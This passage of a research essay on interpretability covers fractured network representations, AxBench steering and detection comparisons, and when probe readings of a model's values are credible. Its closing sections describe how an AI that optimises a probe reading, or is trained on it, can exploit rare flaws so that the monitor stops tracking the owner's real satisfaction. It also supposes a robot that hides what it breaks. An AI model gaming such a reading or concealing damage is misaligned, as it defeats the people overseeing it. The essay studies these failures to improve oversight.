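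The Picbreeder network and the trained network produce skulls that look identical, but they build them differently. The Picbreeder network uses only 24 distinct patterns, and symmetry appears early. Changing one of its weights may open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network has a patchwork of patterns in its 12 hidden layers, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because a single idea is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated things interfere with one another. They also looked at the activations along other axes and found no hidden order.

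The demonstration is limited because the network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so learning that the two halves match would have helped it little. A language model has to handle sentences it has never seen, so reusing one mechanism would help it more. For large models, Kumar and colleagues offer examples such as GPT-3's arithmetic. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. They concede that such errors may disappear as models grow, but argue that the internal structure could remain disordered.

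Some networks do learn orderly representations. To track the probabilities for five independent objects, each in one of three places, a network needs $3^5-1 = 242$ numbers if it treats every combination separately, but only $5\times2 = 10$ if it treats each object by itself. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) compares solutions of these two sizes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, and concludes in favor of the compact one. But those sequences were designed to have separate parts, and the world may not divide so cleanly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull experiment, proposes an additional training loss that rewards regular representations instead of relying on them to appear on their own.

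Fracture would be a serious problem for locating values. If a robot had one mechanism for its owner's annoyance in the kitchen and another for her annoyance in the garden, a probe trained on kitchen scenes would find only the first. If both mechanisms worked, the robot's behaviour wouldn't reveal that they were separate. Researchers could check for fracture by training the probe in one setting and testing it in others, then seeing whether steering along the same direction works in all of them.

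### Steering and detection on new prompts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a large comparison of this kind with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each of 500 concepts in each setting, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they gave the methods 144 labelled examples. They then asked which methods could detect the concept in new text and which could make the model bring it into its answers to new instructions. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

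$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A method can't win by making the model repeat "bridge" for a whole page.

Asking the model to include the concept worked better than every form of steering, and fine-tuning came next. Methods that read the activations did best at detection. They included taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept, which is also how persona vectors are computed. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, autoencoders came close to a standard fine-tuning method at steering. Much of the original shortfall may therefore come from choosing the wrong feature or misnaming it, mistakes that would matter just as much to someone looking for a value.

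Searching for directions can still be worthwhile even though prompting works, because a prompt can make a model talk about kindness without showing where the model represents the concept. The detection results are more relevant and are encouraging, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote those that didn't. A direction could therefore partly track which model wrote the text. Wu and colleagues' test offers some protection because it includes texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote using related words in a different sense. A researcher who labels recordings of a robot's work needs similar protection against finding a direction that tracks whether the work looks good on camera rather than whether it is good.

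### What makes a reading credible

The strongest reply to these failures is that testing on new cases would catch many of them. Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps broke down when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. A real mechanism for tracking who gave what to whom should work for any name. Such tests would also expose a memorising probe, or a direction that holds only in the kitchen.

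Agreement between methods also helps if they could have gone wrong independently. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations share most of their weaknesses. An autoencoder trained without labels shares fewer with a method that takes the difference between average activations on labelled prompts. Agreement between these two is therefore stronger evidence, if they find nearly the same direction and steering along it has the predicted effect. But a mistake in defining the target affects every method. If every label records what looked good to a rater, the methods may agree perfectly on the wrong concept.

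Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the field on the ground that networks contain implicit explanations, and that how well a proposed explanation fits a network is well defined. They also require explanations to be falsifiable. Their defence depends on a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, which they argue must hold for the field to succeed. Even if fit is well defined, several explanations can fit the same network equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found.

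A more modest defence does not require a single true explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying quantities but the same predictions, and Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations of networks might likewise be judged by whether they predict and control behaviour. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

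On this pragmatic view, a model's internals are one source of evidence among several. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot hides what it breaks. A probe flags 90% of robots that do this and 10% of those that don't. If it flags this robot, the probability rises to 50%. If a behavioural test with the same error rates also flags it, the probability rises to 90%, provided the two tests make their mistakes independently. Neither test has to reveal the robot's true algorithm to be useful. But if both relied on the same mislabelled recordings, the second would add little to the first.

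### When the reading becomes a target

All of these checks describe a system as it was when someone examined it. They are much weaker evidence about a system that searches for high readings. Suppose a robot's reading of its owner's satisfaction is exactly right except in one plan in 10,000, where some unusual feature of the scene adds 10 to the reading. Suppose also that her true satisfaction is normally distributed across plans with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the reading and her satisfaction is then 0.995, and a test on 1,000 random plans has a 90% chance of including none of the odd ones.

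If the robot picks the plan with the highest reading from a set of 100 plans, her true satisfaction averages about 2.5. If it picks from 100,000, the set contains about ten odd plans, and one of them almost certainly has the highest reading. Her satisfaction then averages only about 1.5, lower than with the smaller set, although the best of the 100,000 plans would have given her 4.4.

Training on the reading can also make it unreliable. Write the reading for a scene $x$ as $v^\top h_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The designers chose $v$ by studying the network at one setting of $\theta$, and training changes $\theta$. If the training rewards high readings, an update can increase the reward by making the owner more satisfied or by changing how the activations relate to her satisfaction. Training rewards both in the same way, so $v$ may stop tracking her satisfaction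 even if it passed every test beforehand and nobody intended the change.

This threatens the value concept itself, and a more detailed original measurement doesn't fix it. Designers can keep some measurements out of training, so that training puts no direct pressure on them. Afterwards, they can test the direction again on new scenes whose outcomes they have checked by other means. They can also use the direction for less demanding tasks, such as capping activations to keep a model in character, which relies on the measurement mainly where researchers have already tested it.
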